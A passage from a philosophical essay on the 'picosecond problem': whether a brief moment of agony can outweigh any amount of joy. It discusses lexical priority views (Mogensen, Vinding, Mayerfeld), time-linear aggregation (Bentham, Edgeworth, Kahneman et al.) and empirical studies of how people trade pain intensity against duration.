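Bergman's treatment of duration and the number of people matters more for the picosecond. Bergman tentatively keeps both on the real-number scale, so suffering that feels twice as long is twice as bad, and fifty people enjoying a massage is exactly 25 percent better than forty. Only differences in intensity and quality may not follow ordinary arithmetic. Apart from measuring duration by how it feels, this view combines time-linear aggregation with lexical priority, which together produce the picosecond problem.

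### From ten billion tortured lives to one

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives lexical priority from principles that many people accept before they have any opinion about it. The argument compares populations of whole lives. Some lives are worth living, some are barely not worth living, and some consist of torture. Three of its premises concern the structure of the comparisons:

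- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- Separability: adding the same extra people to two populations doesn't change which is better.

The other two premises concern good and bad lives. The torture premise is that some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living. The swamping premise is that adding any group of happy lives along with enough bad lives is worse than adding nobody, even if the bad lives are only barely not worth living.

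The proof first reduces the ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose that a single tortured life were at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say a thousand. By separability, two tortured lives would be at least as good as one tortured life and a thousand barely bad ones, and these would be at least as good as two thousand barely bad ones. With T for a tortured life, b for a barely bad one and ≽ for "at least as good as", the steps are

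T ≽ 1,000b, so 2T ≽ T + 1,000b ≽ 2,000b, and so on.

After enough steps, it follows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion barely bad ones, a thousand for each tortured life. This contradicts the torture premise. The same contradiction follows if we replace a thousand with any other number, so one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

We can now add any number of happy lives to the world, along with one tortured life. By the swamping premise, adding the happy lives with enough barely bad lives would make the world worse. The tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives together, so adding it instead would make the world worse still. Therefore, no number of happy lives, however good, can outweigh one tortured life.

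The first half of this proof starts from priority for a very large number of people in extreme suffering and derives priority for a small number, just as the picosecond argument moves from long durations to short ones. The second half derives priority over joy from priority over mild suffering. This helps defenders of lexical views, because many people are more confident that mild suffering can't add up to torture than that joy can't outweigh torture.

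Mogensen doesn't claim we should accept the conclusion, and doubts it gets much support from intuition. Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and some of its citizens leave when they find out. Readers sympathise with them, and Jamie Mayerfeld has used an older version of the case as evidence for lexical priority. But leaving does nothing for the child, and Mogensen thinks readers are reacting to the wrong of using the child rather than ranking two outcomes. Suppose instead that the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness didn't depend on the child's misery, but rescuing the child would destroy that happiness. Mogensen would then no longer have the intuition that the happiness can't justify letting the misery continue.

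Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with the conclusion is that it seems to make the end of all sentient life desirable, since someone in the future will almost certainly live a tortured life. A defender could set the threshold at a life so terrible that perhaps nobody will ever live it. The conclusion also only ranks outcomes, so there may be strong independent reasons to preserve humanity. Mogensen expects many readers will still want to reject a premise.

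Mogensen can't take giving up transitivity seriously. Without separability, whether it's good to have children could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Derek Parfit found absurd. Completeness is easier to give up, because some populations are plausibly neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. But giving it up hardly helps, because the other premises still imply that no number of happy lives can make up for ten billion tortured ones. By one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, of whom ten billion would be one in a billion billion. The remaining premises also imply that adding happy lives and a single tortured life is never at least as good as adding no lives, so the happy lives still fail to outweigh the tortured one.

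Rejecting the torture premise usually means accepting that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and normally use it as an objection to total utilitarianism. Mogensen suggests that the argument may be a reason to accept it anyway. One could instead say that the two populations can't be compared. On that view, though, if the future contained enough tortured lives, its sudden end would still not be worse than its continuation, however many blissful lives were lost.

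The remaining option is to reject the swamping premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones could cancel them out. One way to do this is to give each life two numbers, the first for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and the second for trivial ones. Totals are then ranked by the first number, with the second used only to break ties. A barely bad life might be (0, −1), a very good one (5, 0) and a tortured one (−100, 0). The tortured life is then worse than any number of barely bad lives, but twenty very good lives are enough to offset it. This differs from the earlier dictionary ranking because the best lives now count toward the same number as agony.

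Mogensen notes that philosophers have rarely discussed the swamping premise, although much may depend on it. The world has about 20 billion chickens and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants at any time. If these animals' lives are barely not worth living, the premise could imply that their combined suffering outweighs all human happiness. Someone who rejects the premise can hold that the best human lives still count for more. For anyone unsure about lexical priority, this is probably the premise most worth examining.

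The argument ranks whole lives, so it doesn't directly apply to the picosecond. A life with a thousand years of delight and a picosecond of agony is presumably well worth living. Someone could apply the same proof to episodes of feeling instead of lives, starting from the premise that enough separate picoseconds of agony are worse than any amount of mild discomfort. A single picosecond of agony would then outweigh any amount of joy. But separability is harder to defend for the parts of one life than for separate people, because how bad an hour of pain is may depend on the hours around it.

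### How defenders answer the picosecond case

Of these arguments, the one from consent seems to support priority for brief agony most directly, because in both versions a single moment is enough. A person fails Tomasik's test by pressing "Stop" once, and Vinding's principle explicitly mentions brief moments. But pressing a button, or even forming the thought that the pain must stop, takes a sizeable part of a second, so nobody can refuse anything within a picosecond. Vinding could treat an isolated picosecond of agony like the agony of an animal, and count it because it is as intense as suffering that people find unbearable. Its intensity alone would then give it priority, and the sufferer's own judgement, which was supposed to justify the priority, would play no part.

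One of Vinding's best examples is also weaker when the suffering is brief. Vinding asks whether it would be better for the person dearest to us to go on living but endure suffering they find unendurable, or to die painlessly, with no suffering for anyone else. Vinding finds death clearly better. That is a reasonable answer if the suffering resembles Cowart's. But if it lasts one second and a long, happy life follows, most people would surely choose life for someone they love and for themselves.

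Vinding gives lexical priority even to a split second of unendurable suffering, but notes that others can defend lexical priority while requiring a minimum duration, as Mayerfeld does. Vinding's main defense of including such brief suffering is that our intuitions about a second of agony are untrustworthy. Because we think we could bear anything for a second, we imagine bearable suffering, when the suffering in question is unendurable. People in the worst suffering find no comfort in its being short, and a second of it may feel like an eternity.

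Vinding offers two exercises to correct for this. One is to multiply every duration in a trade by the same large number. Multiplied by a billion, a second of agony becomes more than thirty years, and the joy, multiplied by the same factor, may no longer seem enough to outweigh it. Someone who believes in time-linear aggregation should give the same answer before and after the multiplication. For a picosecond, the factor has to be 10²¹ to reach thirty years, and an hour of joy then becomes about 114 million billion years. That is too long to imagine, and people who distrust their judgement about unimaginably short agony have no obvious reason to trust it here. A supporter of the outweighing view can also start from the judgement that an hour of joy easily outweighs a picosecond of agony, and infer that the same holds for the multiplied durations.

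The other exercise is to divide the joy into one-second pieces and give each piece to a different being. A vast number of beings who each exist for one blissful second may not seem very valuable. Vinding concludes that we give little weight to any experience that lasts only a second, so our indifference to a second of agony is weak evidence about how bad agony is. This is a good reason to discount the intuition that a second of agony hardly matters, but it applies equally to the same intuition about a second of bliss, so it doesn't show which outweighs the other.

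A reader once told Vinding that one second of the most extreme suffering, with no after-effects, would be better than a broken leg, and inferred that milder suffering can outweigh any amount of extreme suffering. Vinding replied that a broken leg is hardly mild, and that a judgment about one second does not justify a conclusion about any amount. Someone who thinks agony must last a while to gain priority can make the second reply. Combining lexical priority with time-linear aggregation rules it out, because on that view what is true of one second is true of any length.

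Bergman, who ended up undecided about brief agony, is in much the same position. Bergman doesn't trust intuition in either direction and has no clear idea what the ideal egoist would choose when the torture lasts microseconds. Bergman doubts that full agony can be so brief, and also suspects that very short suffering matters less even at the same intensity. Time-linear aggregation allows for that, but it also implies that if a second of agony has priority over joy, a picosecond does too. If Bergman suspects that the picosecond lacks this priority, Bergman has to give up either the tentative belief that twice as much suffering is twice as bad or lexical priority.

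## The case that enough joy can outweigh any suffering

Someone in Bergman's position can keep the belief that twice as much suffering is twice as bad and give up lexical priority instead. The result is the outweighing view, which comes with a theory of how pleasure and pain add up over time. That theory is older than the modern lexical views, and it lets supporters argue for the outweighing view directly rather than only point to the oddities of the alternatives.

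### From Bentham's list to Edgeworth's machine

In a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, listed what makes a pleasure or pain greater or smaller for the person who feels it. Intensity and duration come first, followed by how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, Bentham would add up the values of the pleasures it causes each person, subtract the pains, and combine the results for everyone affected. Even the worst pain is part of the same sum as the pleasures. But the chapter gives no unit for intensity and no formula for combining intensity with duration.

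The economist William Stanley Jevons adopted Bentham's list in *The theory of political economy*, and Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), proposed as a unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Edgeworth counts all such increases as equal. If someone preferred one to another, it could only be because it was more pleasant, but then it would contain a noticeable difference and so consist of at least two units. The total happiness in a period is the number of these units, counted over every moment and every person. Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that continuously traces the height of someone's pleasure on a moving plate. The person's happiness between two moments is the area under the trace, which is the integral of intensity over time given earlier for pain.

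Edgeworth's unit, the just noticeable step in pleasure or pain, rules out lexical priority because every step counts equally. If agony is 500 steps below neutral, one second of it is exactly as bad as 500 seconds of pain one step below neutral, which some amount of mild pleasure can outweigh. A defender of lexical priority has to deny that the steps are equal, and can plausibly do so, because a sufferer may care far more about the step from bearable to unbearable than about another step that is just as noticeable. Edgeworth concedes that the equality of the steps is a first principle that nobody can prove. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) describes his project of making utilitarianism an exact science based on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. Edgeworth thought that people treat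 the units as equal only imperfectly and would do so fully only when their evolution was complete, but this prediction gives nobody a reason to accept the equality now.

### When the value of an experience is an area

More than a century later, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, derived the area formula from conditions that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. They begin with a record of how good or bad each moment of an experience feels. They assume only that moments can be ranked from worst to best and that one level is neutral, neither good nor bad. Their main theorem has three numbered conditions:

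1. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience doesn't change its total value.
2. Making some moments feel better never lowers the total.
3. If one stretch of experience is better than another, putting it in the other's place improves the whole, whatever comes before and after.

The first condition rules out averaging pleasure over time. An hour of bliss followed by a neutral hour has half the average pleasure of the bliss alone, but the same total. Anyone who judges experiences by how they feel will find the second condition hard to deny.

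The argument depends mostly on the third, which makes the value of each stretch independent of its neighbours. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this would be unreasonable if the stretches were activities. Whether a strenuous walk or a book is better in the afternoon, for example, depends on whether someone played tennis all morning. But the tennis matters because it changes how the walk feels, which the record already includes. The exhaustion of someone in the tenth hour of pain is likewise part of how bad that hour feels, so it shouldn't be counted again.

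Someone who thinks agony must last a while to gain priority will reject this condition. Suppose half a second of agony is less bad than a migraine, but a full second is worse than any number of migraines. Replacing a migraine with half a second of agony then improves most lives, but it makes a life far worse if the added agony immediately follows another half-second of agony.

When the conditions hold, together with a technical one discussed below, experiences rank by

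V = ∫ v(i(t)) dt,

where i(t) is now how good or bad the experience feels at time t, with pain below zero, and v converts each level of feeling into a value, with v(0) = 0. The same v applies throughout, so a minute at the start counts as much as a minute at the end. For a constant pain the integral is simply v(i) multiplied by the duration. Time-linear aggregation is therefore a result of the theorem and not one of its assumptions. It also follows that only the total time at each level matters, so a trillion separate picoseconds of agony are exactly as bad as one unbroken second. This is the second premise of the picosecond argument together with its reverse.

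The function v can be as steep as anyone likes, so a pain rated 8 could be a million times as bad as one rated 4. Kahneman and colleagues also give a stronger theorem that removes this freedom by assuming that the ranking of two experiences never changes when both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time. Relief from 9 to 8 is then worth as much as relief from 2 to 1, and the total is the plain area under the curve. This assumption is close to Edgeworth's about equal steps, and supporters of the outweighing view don't need it. Many of them think agony is far worse than its position on a ten-point scale suggests.

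The dictionary ranking, which compares agony first and everything else second, satisfies all three numbered conditions. Neutral time adds nothing to the total for agony or the total for everything else, a better moment never makes a world worse, and because both totals are sums, a better stretch always improves the whole. But the ranking violates continuity, a technical condition that Kahneman and colleagues put in an appendix. Roughly, if one experience is worse than another, any experience that feels almost exactly like the first at every moment must also be worse than the second. Suppose the lexical threshold is at pain level 9. An hour at 9 is worse than half an hour at 9, so by continuity an hour at 8.999…, with enough nines, must also be worse than half an hour at 9. The dictionary ranking instead treats the half hour at 9 as worse, however many nines there are, because the hour just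 below 9 contains no agony.

The theorem therefore doesn't refute the any-duration view. It shows that the view's supporters can accept everything in the theory about time and need only reject the claim that very slight differences in intensity make slight differences in value, which the spectrum argument also assumes. The theorem also doesn't imply that only pleasure and pain matter. Kahneman and colleagues apply it only where someone has already judged that the quality of experience is what counts.

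### What a picosecond costs

If v gives agony a finite negative value and some joy a positive one, the joy needed to outweigh an agony is proportional to the agony's length, as in the earlier table. The exchange rate, r, is the amount of joy that makes up for one second of agony. Supporters of the outweighing view don't have to find a minimum duration below which agony loses its special status, because they don't think agony has special status at any duration. It also doesn't matter much whether anyone can feel agony for a picosecond. If they can, enough joy can outweigh it, as with any longer agony.

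Critics of the view usually say that it gives agony too little weight. They think of burning to death and can't imagine a joy that would make up for it. The essay *Some thoughts on negative utilitarianism* accepts that no happiness we can imagine may outweigh the worst suffering we can imagine, but answers that the amount required may be unimaginable. The theory sets no upper limit on how much happiness may be needed to outweigh suffering.

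The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a similar point in reply to Bergman. Someone can reject lexical priority and still think that only trillions upon trillions of years of bliss could outweigh a single second of cluster headache. Even at a trillion years per second, the low end of this range, eight billion people each living a century in unbroken bliss would not outweigh one second of it. Someone with this view would choose relieving cluster headaches over making happy people happier in almost any real case. Thornley concludes that such a person gets the practical implications of lexical priority without its theoretical problems. Bergman agrees that the difference between an unimaginably large number and an infinite one can sometimes not matter.

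A high rate of this kind also avoids Ord's objection to giving suffering extra weight. Ord asked what it could mean for a unit of suffering to count for more than a unit of happiness. Thornley's suggestion can be read as a claim about how many units of suffering a cluster headache contains, with each unit counting as much as a unit of happiness.

But at a high rate, even brief agony takes a lot of joy to outweigh. At a trillion years per second, it takes a year of bliss to outweigh a picosecond of cluster headache. At a trillion trillion years per second, it takes a trillion years. The populated world from the opening example has ten trillion years of delight, which is still ten times more than enough. If the rate were another hundred times higher, that delight would fall short, and the empty world would be better because of one picosecond, just as on the any-duration view. People who find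 that verdict absurd have a reason to keep r below a certain size, while those who want agony to come first in practice have a reason to raise it. Many intermediate rates are possible, but the outweighing view makes the picosecond trivial only if the rate is low enough.

The practical agreement with lexical views also has limits. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. If each of them had a century of bliss, and a trillion years of bliss outweighed one second of cluster headache, their joy would outweigh about 32 billion years of cluster headache. On a lexical view, it would not outweigh any. Spread evenly, though, that suffering comes to only a hundred picoseconds per person, so the two views would disagree about this future only if it contained almost no extreme suffering.

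### How people trade intensity against time

If v exists, studies of how people compare pains might reveal its shape. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton (2024) reviewed such studies in *Short agony or long ache* for the Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how long farm animals spend in pain at four levels: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. They found surprisingly few studies in which people judged pain they were feeling or had just felt.

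The clearest trade between intensity and time comes from Carvalho and colleagues (2014), who questioned women during labour or soon after it. The women preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and 18 hours at 1 to two hours at 9. Rating multiplied by hours is the same for both options in each pair, 10 in the first and 18 in the second, so a woman who judged pain that way would have had no preference. The women evidently thought that pain gets worse faster than its rating rises.

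Other researchers have estimated how much worse severe pain is than mild pain. Lai and colleagues (2005) asked people with low back pain how many years in their condition they would exchange for relief, and the answers implied that severe pain was about 12 times as bad as mild pain. Wetherington and colleagues (2014) asked a similar question about chronic pain. The ratio was 6.5 on a written test but only 1.7 in face-to-face interviews, which suggests that it depends heavily on how researchers ask.

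Wallenstein and colleagues (1980) studied patients with postsurgical or cancer pain, using seven verbal categories from "just noticeable", numbered 2, to "excruciating", numbered 8. The curve that best fits the surgical patients' answers is roughly the cube of the category number, which makes excruciating pain about 63 times as bad as just noticeable pain. For the cancer patients, the ratio is about 19. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give larger ratios, 496 and 94, because they measure from category 1, below "just noticeable".

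A commenter on their essay objected that the steepness of such curves may come from the labels. "Severe" and "excruciating" may be further apart in intensity than "just noticeable" and "weak", even though their numbers are equally spaced. This is a good objection to the claim that badness grows faster than intensity, but a weaker one to the ratio between the top and bottom categories, which stays the same however the categories in between are spaced.

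Laboratory studies of brief pain have produced much larger ratios. According to Schuck-Paim and colleagues, the strongest electric shocks in one experiment felt more than 3,000 times worse than the mildest, and people who touched surfaces between 43 and 51 degrees judged the worst pain to be 4,000 to 25,000 times as intense as the mildest.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, propose that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, whereas a scale from 0 to 10, if taken literally, allows a factor of only ten. They asked 97 adults aged 21 to 64 to compare the most painful experience they could remember with the second most painful, and to do the same for pleasure. More than half rated the top experience at least twice as strong as the next one down. If each step down from the worst pain halves the intensity,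 seven steps cover a factor of 128. But they asked only about the step between the top two experiences, and the rest is extrapolation from a small pilot.

People's overall impressions of a past pain leave out most of its duration. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14 degrees for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Among colonoscopy patients, the length of the procedure had almost no correlation with how bad they later said it was (0.03), while the average of the pain at its worst and in the last moments predicted their answers fairly well (0.67). People may still think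 duration is important, since most participants in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had been longer, and people who compare such options explicitly nearly always choose less pain. But the results are a reason to distrust impressions of how bad a very long or very short pain would be.

Some findings from health economics conflict with time-linear aggregation more directly. Stalmeier and colleagues (2007) and Scalone and colleagues (2015) found that many people would rather live in a severe state of ill health than die, but only up to some maximum time, after which they would rather be dead. If a constant state has the same value every month, its total has the same sign after one month as after a hundred, so it should be worth living through for any length of time or for none. A defender of the theorem can reply that the state doesn't stay constant, because despair grows and a condition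 tolerable for a month may feel worse after ten years. The first few months may also have a special use, such as giving people time to say goodbye. Jonker and Norman's (2022) results are harder to accommodate, because most of their respondents chose between health states as if they were adding severity to duration, and only a minority as if they were multiplying. Defenders of the area formula would therefore be unwise to appeal to what ordinary people choose.

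The size of the ratio can decide practical questions. Schuck-Paim and colleagues compare two problems for chickens raised for meat. When slaughterhouses set electrical stunning to limit damage to the carcass, the average bird spends 70 seconds in excruciating pain. Lameness gives the average bird 193,068 seconds of disabling pain and 805,464 seconds of hurtful pain. Excruciating pain would have to be nearly 3,000 times as bad as disabling pain for better stunning to be the higher priority, or more than 14,000 times as bad if hurtful pain counted as much as disabling pain. The ratio would have to exceed 300,000 for better stunning to take priority over the chronic hunger of breeding birds.

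None of this evidence can distinguish a huge finite ratio from an infinite one. Someone who refuses to endure a minute of agony in exchange for a billion years of joy may think that no amount of joy is enough, like Bergman's egoist, or may just require more than a billion years. Accepting the trade would be more informative, because it would show that, for that person at least, a finite amount of joy could outweigh a minute of that pain. Studies of this kind could therefore provide evidence against lexical priority but could never confirm it. Questions about how many times worse one pain is than another can't confirm it either, because they invite a finite answer.

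The studies also don't cover the pains in dispute. Schuck-Paim and colleagues define excruciating pain as pain that nobody would normally tolerate even for a few seconds, and they doubt that the patients in these studies had felt it. Measurements of pains up to 8 don't show whether the curve continues smoothly to a finite value at 9 or rises to infinity there. Most of the studies compare pains with other pains or with lost years of life, while the outweighing view is about pain and joy.

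For the same reasons, the studies don't support Thornley's very high rates. If a second of mild pleasure makes up for a second of the mildest heat pain, a ratio of 25,000 implies that about seven hours of mild pleasure make up for a second of the worst heat pain. A rate of a trillion years per second is more than a million billion times higher. People who accept such a rate must be relying on testimony or experience for their view of what agony is like, much as defenders of lexical priority do.

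### Haydn and the oyster

The rule that gives little weight to brief agony also gives great weight to faint pleasure if it lasts long enough. In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like life with hardly any consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that if this life were long enough, it would be better than a far richer one.

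Roger Crisp (2006) imagines a soul in heaven choosing between two lives. It can be born as the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success, friends and travel, and die at 77. Or it can be born as an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's average moment is 50,000 times as pleasant as the oyster's, the oyster will have had more total pleasure after 3.85 million years, but most people would still choose Haydn's life.

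The oyster case also matters for suffering, because on the outweighing view the joy need not be intense. If bliss is 100,000 times as good as the oyster's pleasure, a trillion years of bliss is worth the same as 100,000 trillion years of that pleasure. Someone who would accept a second of cluster headache for the bliss should then accept it for the oyster's pleasure. Critics who can just about imagine ecstasy making up for agony may find it much harder to believe that drowsy contentment could.

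McTaggart accepted the conclusion and thought that any repugnance people felt towards it was mistaken. Michael Huemer (2008) suggests that people make this mistake because nobody can grasp the lengths of time involved. He discusses the claim, defended by Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, that some intense pleasures are better than any amount of mild pleasure. One second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure, and people can grasp both durations. Fifty years contains about 1.6 billion seconds, so if that judgement is right and value is proportional to time, 1.6 trillion years of mild pleasure is better than fifty years of ecstasy, even though the fifty years may well seem better than any length of mild pleasure.

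Huemer reverses Vinding's exercise, which multiplied a second of agony into decades to make it seem more serious. He shrinks decades of ecstasy to a second to make them seem less significant. Both exercises assume that value is proportional to time, so neither will persuade someone who doubts that. Still, Huemer's explanation has the advantage of starting from a comparison between times people can imagine, and the experiments on duration neglect give independent reason to think people judge long experiences badly.

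Another reply is that Haydn's life contains goods besides pleasure, including achievement, friendship and the development of the symphony. The outweighing view is compatible with this, since enough joy could outweigh any suffering without being the only good. But if those other goods have a finite value on the same scale as pleasure, a long enough oyster life will still be worth more than Haydn's. To prevent this, they must have lexical priority over the oyster's pleasure, or the oyster's pleasure must stop adding up. The reply also doesn't apply if Haydn merely dreams the whole life, with all its enjoyment and no achievements.

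John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are so superior in quality that no quantity of lower pleasure could match them. On this view, no length of oyster life could match Haydn's delight. A supporter of the outweighing view can accept this, because a superior kind of joy makes suffering easier to outweigh. But if the value of the higher pleasure is also proportional to its length, the picosecond argument applies to it. If some length of oyster life were at least as good as one picosecond of Haydn's delight, a trillion times that length would be at least as good as a trillion picoseconds, or one second, of it. So anyone who thinks a second of the delight is better than any oyster life must think the same about a picosecond of it. This seems at least as strange as the corresponding claim about agony.

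The theorem allows a more modest way to keep the oyster from overtaking Haydn, because it requires only that v never fall as experience improves. So v could be zero for every pleasure up to the oyster's level, and the warm bath would be worth nothing, however long it lasted. But v has to be continuous, so pleasures just above that level have a very small positive value, and a slightly happier oyster would still overtake Haydn, though it would take longer. No such oyster would overtake him if further years of mild pleasure lost value so quickly that their total never reached the value of Haydn's life. But this would break the third condition, because the value of a year would depend on how many similar years came before it, and the theorem would no longer provide a reason to add up pain evenly over time.

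Lexical priority for agony doesn't rank Haydn's life above the oyster's either. The lexical form of the any-duration view still adds up pleasure over time, so a long enough oyster life is better than a Haydn life without agony. If Haydn's life contains a single picosecond of agony and the oyster's contains none, the oyster's life is better even if it lasts only an afternoon.

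## Views on which agony must last a while to count fully

Someone can find it absurd that a picosecond of agony could outweigh any amount of joy, and still believe that no amount of joy could make up for an hour of torture. To hold both views, they have to deny that the badness of the hour is just the sum of the badness of its moments. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld defends a view of this kind. According to *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020), he holds that extreme suffering of a certain intensity and duration is worse than any amount of mild suffering. On the minimum-duration view, no amount of joy can outweigh such suffering either.

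### Three seconds of torture

Vinding uses a theorem by the philosophers Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to explain how such a view can work. One bad is strongly inferior to another if a single instance of it is worse than any number of instances of the other. It is weakly inferior if, for some number m, m instances of it are worse than any number of instances of the other. Vinding compares a second of torture with a second of pain from a stubbed toe. If m is 3, three seconds of torture are worse than any amount of toe-stubbing, but enough toe-stubbing is worse than one or two seconds of torture.

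A list could contain, in order, a second of stubbed toe and then one, two and three seconds of torture. Enough instances of each item are worse than one instance of the next. Two two-second tortures, for example, contain four seconds of torture, which is more than three. But no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three seconds of torture. Vinding concludes that a lexical view doesn't need an abrupt step at which one item is worse than any number of the item before it.

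This works only if separate seconds of torture count together. Vinding notes that defenders can require the seconds to come in one unbroken streak, require only that they fall within one person's life, or count them wherever they occur. If they must come in one streak, a million separate two-second tortures lack priority, so some amount of toe-stubbing is at least as bad as all of them. A three-second torture is worse than that amount of toe-stubbing, and so worse than the million tortures. The same reasoning applies to any number of two-second tortures, so there is again an abrupt step between two seconds and three.

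On the versions without the abrupt step, a picosecond of torture can still outweigh any amount of joy. If torture anywhere counts toward the three seconds, past torture has already crossed the threshold, as with the earlier threshold on the world's total suffering, so every further picosecond has priority. If the three seconds must fall within one life, every further picosecond has priority for anyone who has already been tortured that long. Of the three versions, only the single-streak version always allows enough joy to outweigh an isolated picosecond.

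### When a steady pain becomes unbearable

In Vinding's consent-based version, a steady pain gains priority only once it becomes unbearable. Suppose a woman can consent to a certain pain for fifteen minutes and no longer. If she feels it for a thousand separate minutes, each one is bearable, and joy may be able to outweigh them all. If she feels it for twenty minutes without a break, she can no longer consent after the first fifteen, and the pain gains priority.

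Here the pain has to last long enough to become unbearable, but the unbearable state itself may not have to last. Suppose the pain stops a picosecond after she becomes unable to bear it. Vinding's own principle gives priority to even a brief moment of unbearable suffering, so no joy could outweigh that picosecond. The picosecond argument therefore still holds for unbearable suffering, though it fails for the pain. To escape the argument, a defender has to require that the unbearable suffering itself last a while, unless such a state can't be that brief, which is a separate question.

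### A whole that is worse than its parts

Let T be the shortest time agony must last to take priority over joy. Enough joy outweighs any number of separate agonies shorter than T, but no amount of joy outweighs a single agony that lasts T. That single agony must therefore be worse than any number of shorter ones, not just somewhat worse than its own parts taken separately.

An agony's badness can grow without limit as its length approaches T, rather than leaping at T. Suppose T is 60 seconds and a shorter agony of t seconds has a badness of t/(60 − t). Agonies of 30, 50 and 59 seconds then have a badness of 1, 5 and 59, and one of 59.99 seconds has a badness of 5,999. The joy needed to outweigh an agony grows in the same way. But a million 59-second agonies have a finite total badness of 59 million, so enough joy can outweigh them.

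Some people would instead say that the first moments of pain are the worst, because the shock wears off. This view strengthens the picosecond argument. Suppose each second of an agony is half as bad as the one before. If the first second is 1 unit bad, a whole minute is just under 2 units bad, but sixty separate one-second agonies are 60 units bad, because each is a first second. Dividing an agony into separate pieces then makes it worse, as it did when badness grew with the square root of length, so the argument's second premise holds.

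### One minute against a million bursts

Suppose agony gains priority after one unbroken minute. One woman has a single 60-second agony in an otherwise happy life. Another has a million 59-second agonies spread evenly over eighty years, or a little over half an hour of agony a day. On the minimum-duration view, no amount of joy could make up for the first woman's minute, though enough joy could make up for everything the second woman suffers. The minute therefore counts as worse, although the second woman spends nearly a million times as long in agony.

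Bentham's Bulldog argued against such verdicts by shortening pains a second at a time, and calls claims of this kind "about as obviously false as anything could be". That judgment is hard to dispute when one woman suffers all the short agonies.

The verdict is easier to accept if the short agonies are spread across a million different people, because none of them suffers for a full minute and each may have enough joy of their own to make up for it. But a doctor might have to choose between sparing all million people their agony, which totals nearly two years, and shortening another patient's 60-second agony by one second. On the minimum-duration view, shortening the one agony gives the better outcome, because it brings that agony below the minimum.

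Bruce Tsai raised a similar case in reply to Bergman. If a pain's length can determine whether joy can outweigh it, preventing one hour-long cluster headache could take priority over preventing a million five-minute ones, which add up to nine and a half years. Tsai finds this odd, and the oddity doesn't depend on a tiny difference in length, since an hour is twelve times as long as five minutes. A defender could say that five minutes of a cluster headache is long enough to have priority, but then the same problem arises for a million headaches that fall short of this new minimum.

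Interruptions are another problem for these views. Suppose the minimum is one minute, and a torturer pauses for one second after every 59 seconds of agony and repeats this a million times, which takes almost two years. Enough joy could outweigh the whole ordeal because the victim never suffers for an unbroken minute, yet no amount could outweigh a single minute without a pause. It is also unclear how short a pause can be and still count as an interruption. If a picosecond of relief is enough, inserting one in the middle of a 60-second agony does more good than any amount of joy. That would be awkward for anyone who adopted a minimum duration to avoid giving a picosecond of agony so much importance.

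A better rule lets suffering build up across pauses. Suppose a person's load of suffering rises by one for each second of agony and falls by one for each second of relief, but never below zero. Agony gains priority when the load reaches 60. The torturer's victim has a load of 59 after the first burst, 58 after the pause, and 60 two seconds into the second burst. A picosecond of relief delays priority by only about a picosecond. The exact rates are arbitrary, but people plausibly do recover gradually. The rule doesn't help the woman with 34 agonies a day, though, because she has about 41 minutes of relief between them, so her load always returns to zero.

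Finally, suppose that during each of the torturer's one-second pauses, a drug erases the victim's memory of the torture and restores their body to its earlier condition. Every burst then feels like the first. If the load consists of dread and exhaustion, it returns to zero in each pause, and enough joy could again outweigh almost two years of torture. A defender might accept this, because each burst is no worse than an isolated 59-second agony. Anyone who thinks the drug can't make so much difference has to count the bursts together simply because they happen to the same person. But then agonies decades apart should also count together, and a picosecond of agony will have priority for anyone who has already suffered enough.

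### Dread, exhaustion and vague boundaries

Vinding suggests that three methods of torture used at once might cause suffering worse than any number of stubbed toes, even if enough stubbed toes would be worse than any length of torture by one method. This makes it less strange that a whole could be worse than any number of its parts. But the victim feels the three tortures at the same time, and nobody feels sixty successive seconds of agony that way. Anyone who thinks agony must last a minimum time to count fully therefore has to explain what the earlier seconds contribute.

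One reason to think agony must last a while to count fully is that dread, exhaustion and the loss of hope take time to develop. Someone in the first second of torture may hardly understand what is happening, and after an hour they may no longer believe it will ever end. This is a good reason to think an hour of torture is worse than 3,600 separate seconds of it, but a weaker reason to think that duration itself matters, because dread, like the exhaustion that Kahneman and colleagues discussed, is already part of how bad each moment feels. If the later moments have priority because they feel worse, the picosecond argument applies to a picosecond of that worse feeling.

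To avoid this, a defender can say that torture harms people in a way that no moment-by-moment record would show. Breaking someone's will, for instance, may take time and be bad beyond how it feels. This view is coherent, but it is no longer only about how bad suffering is.

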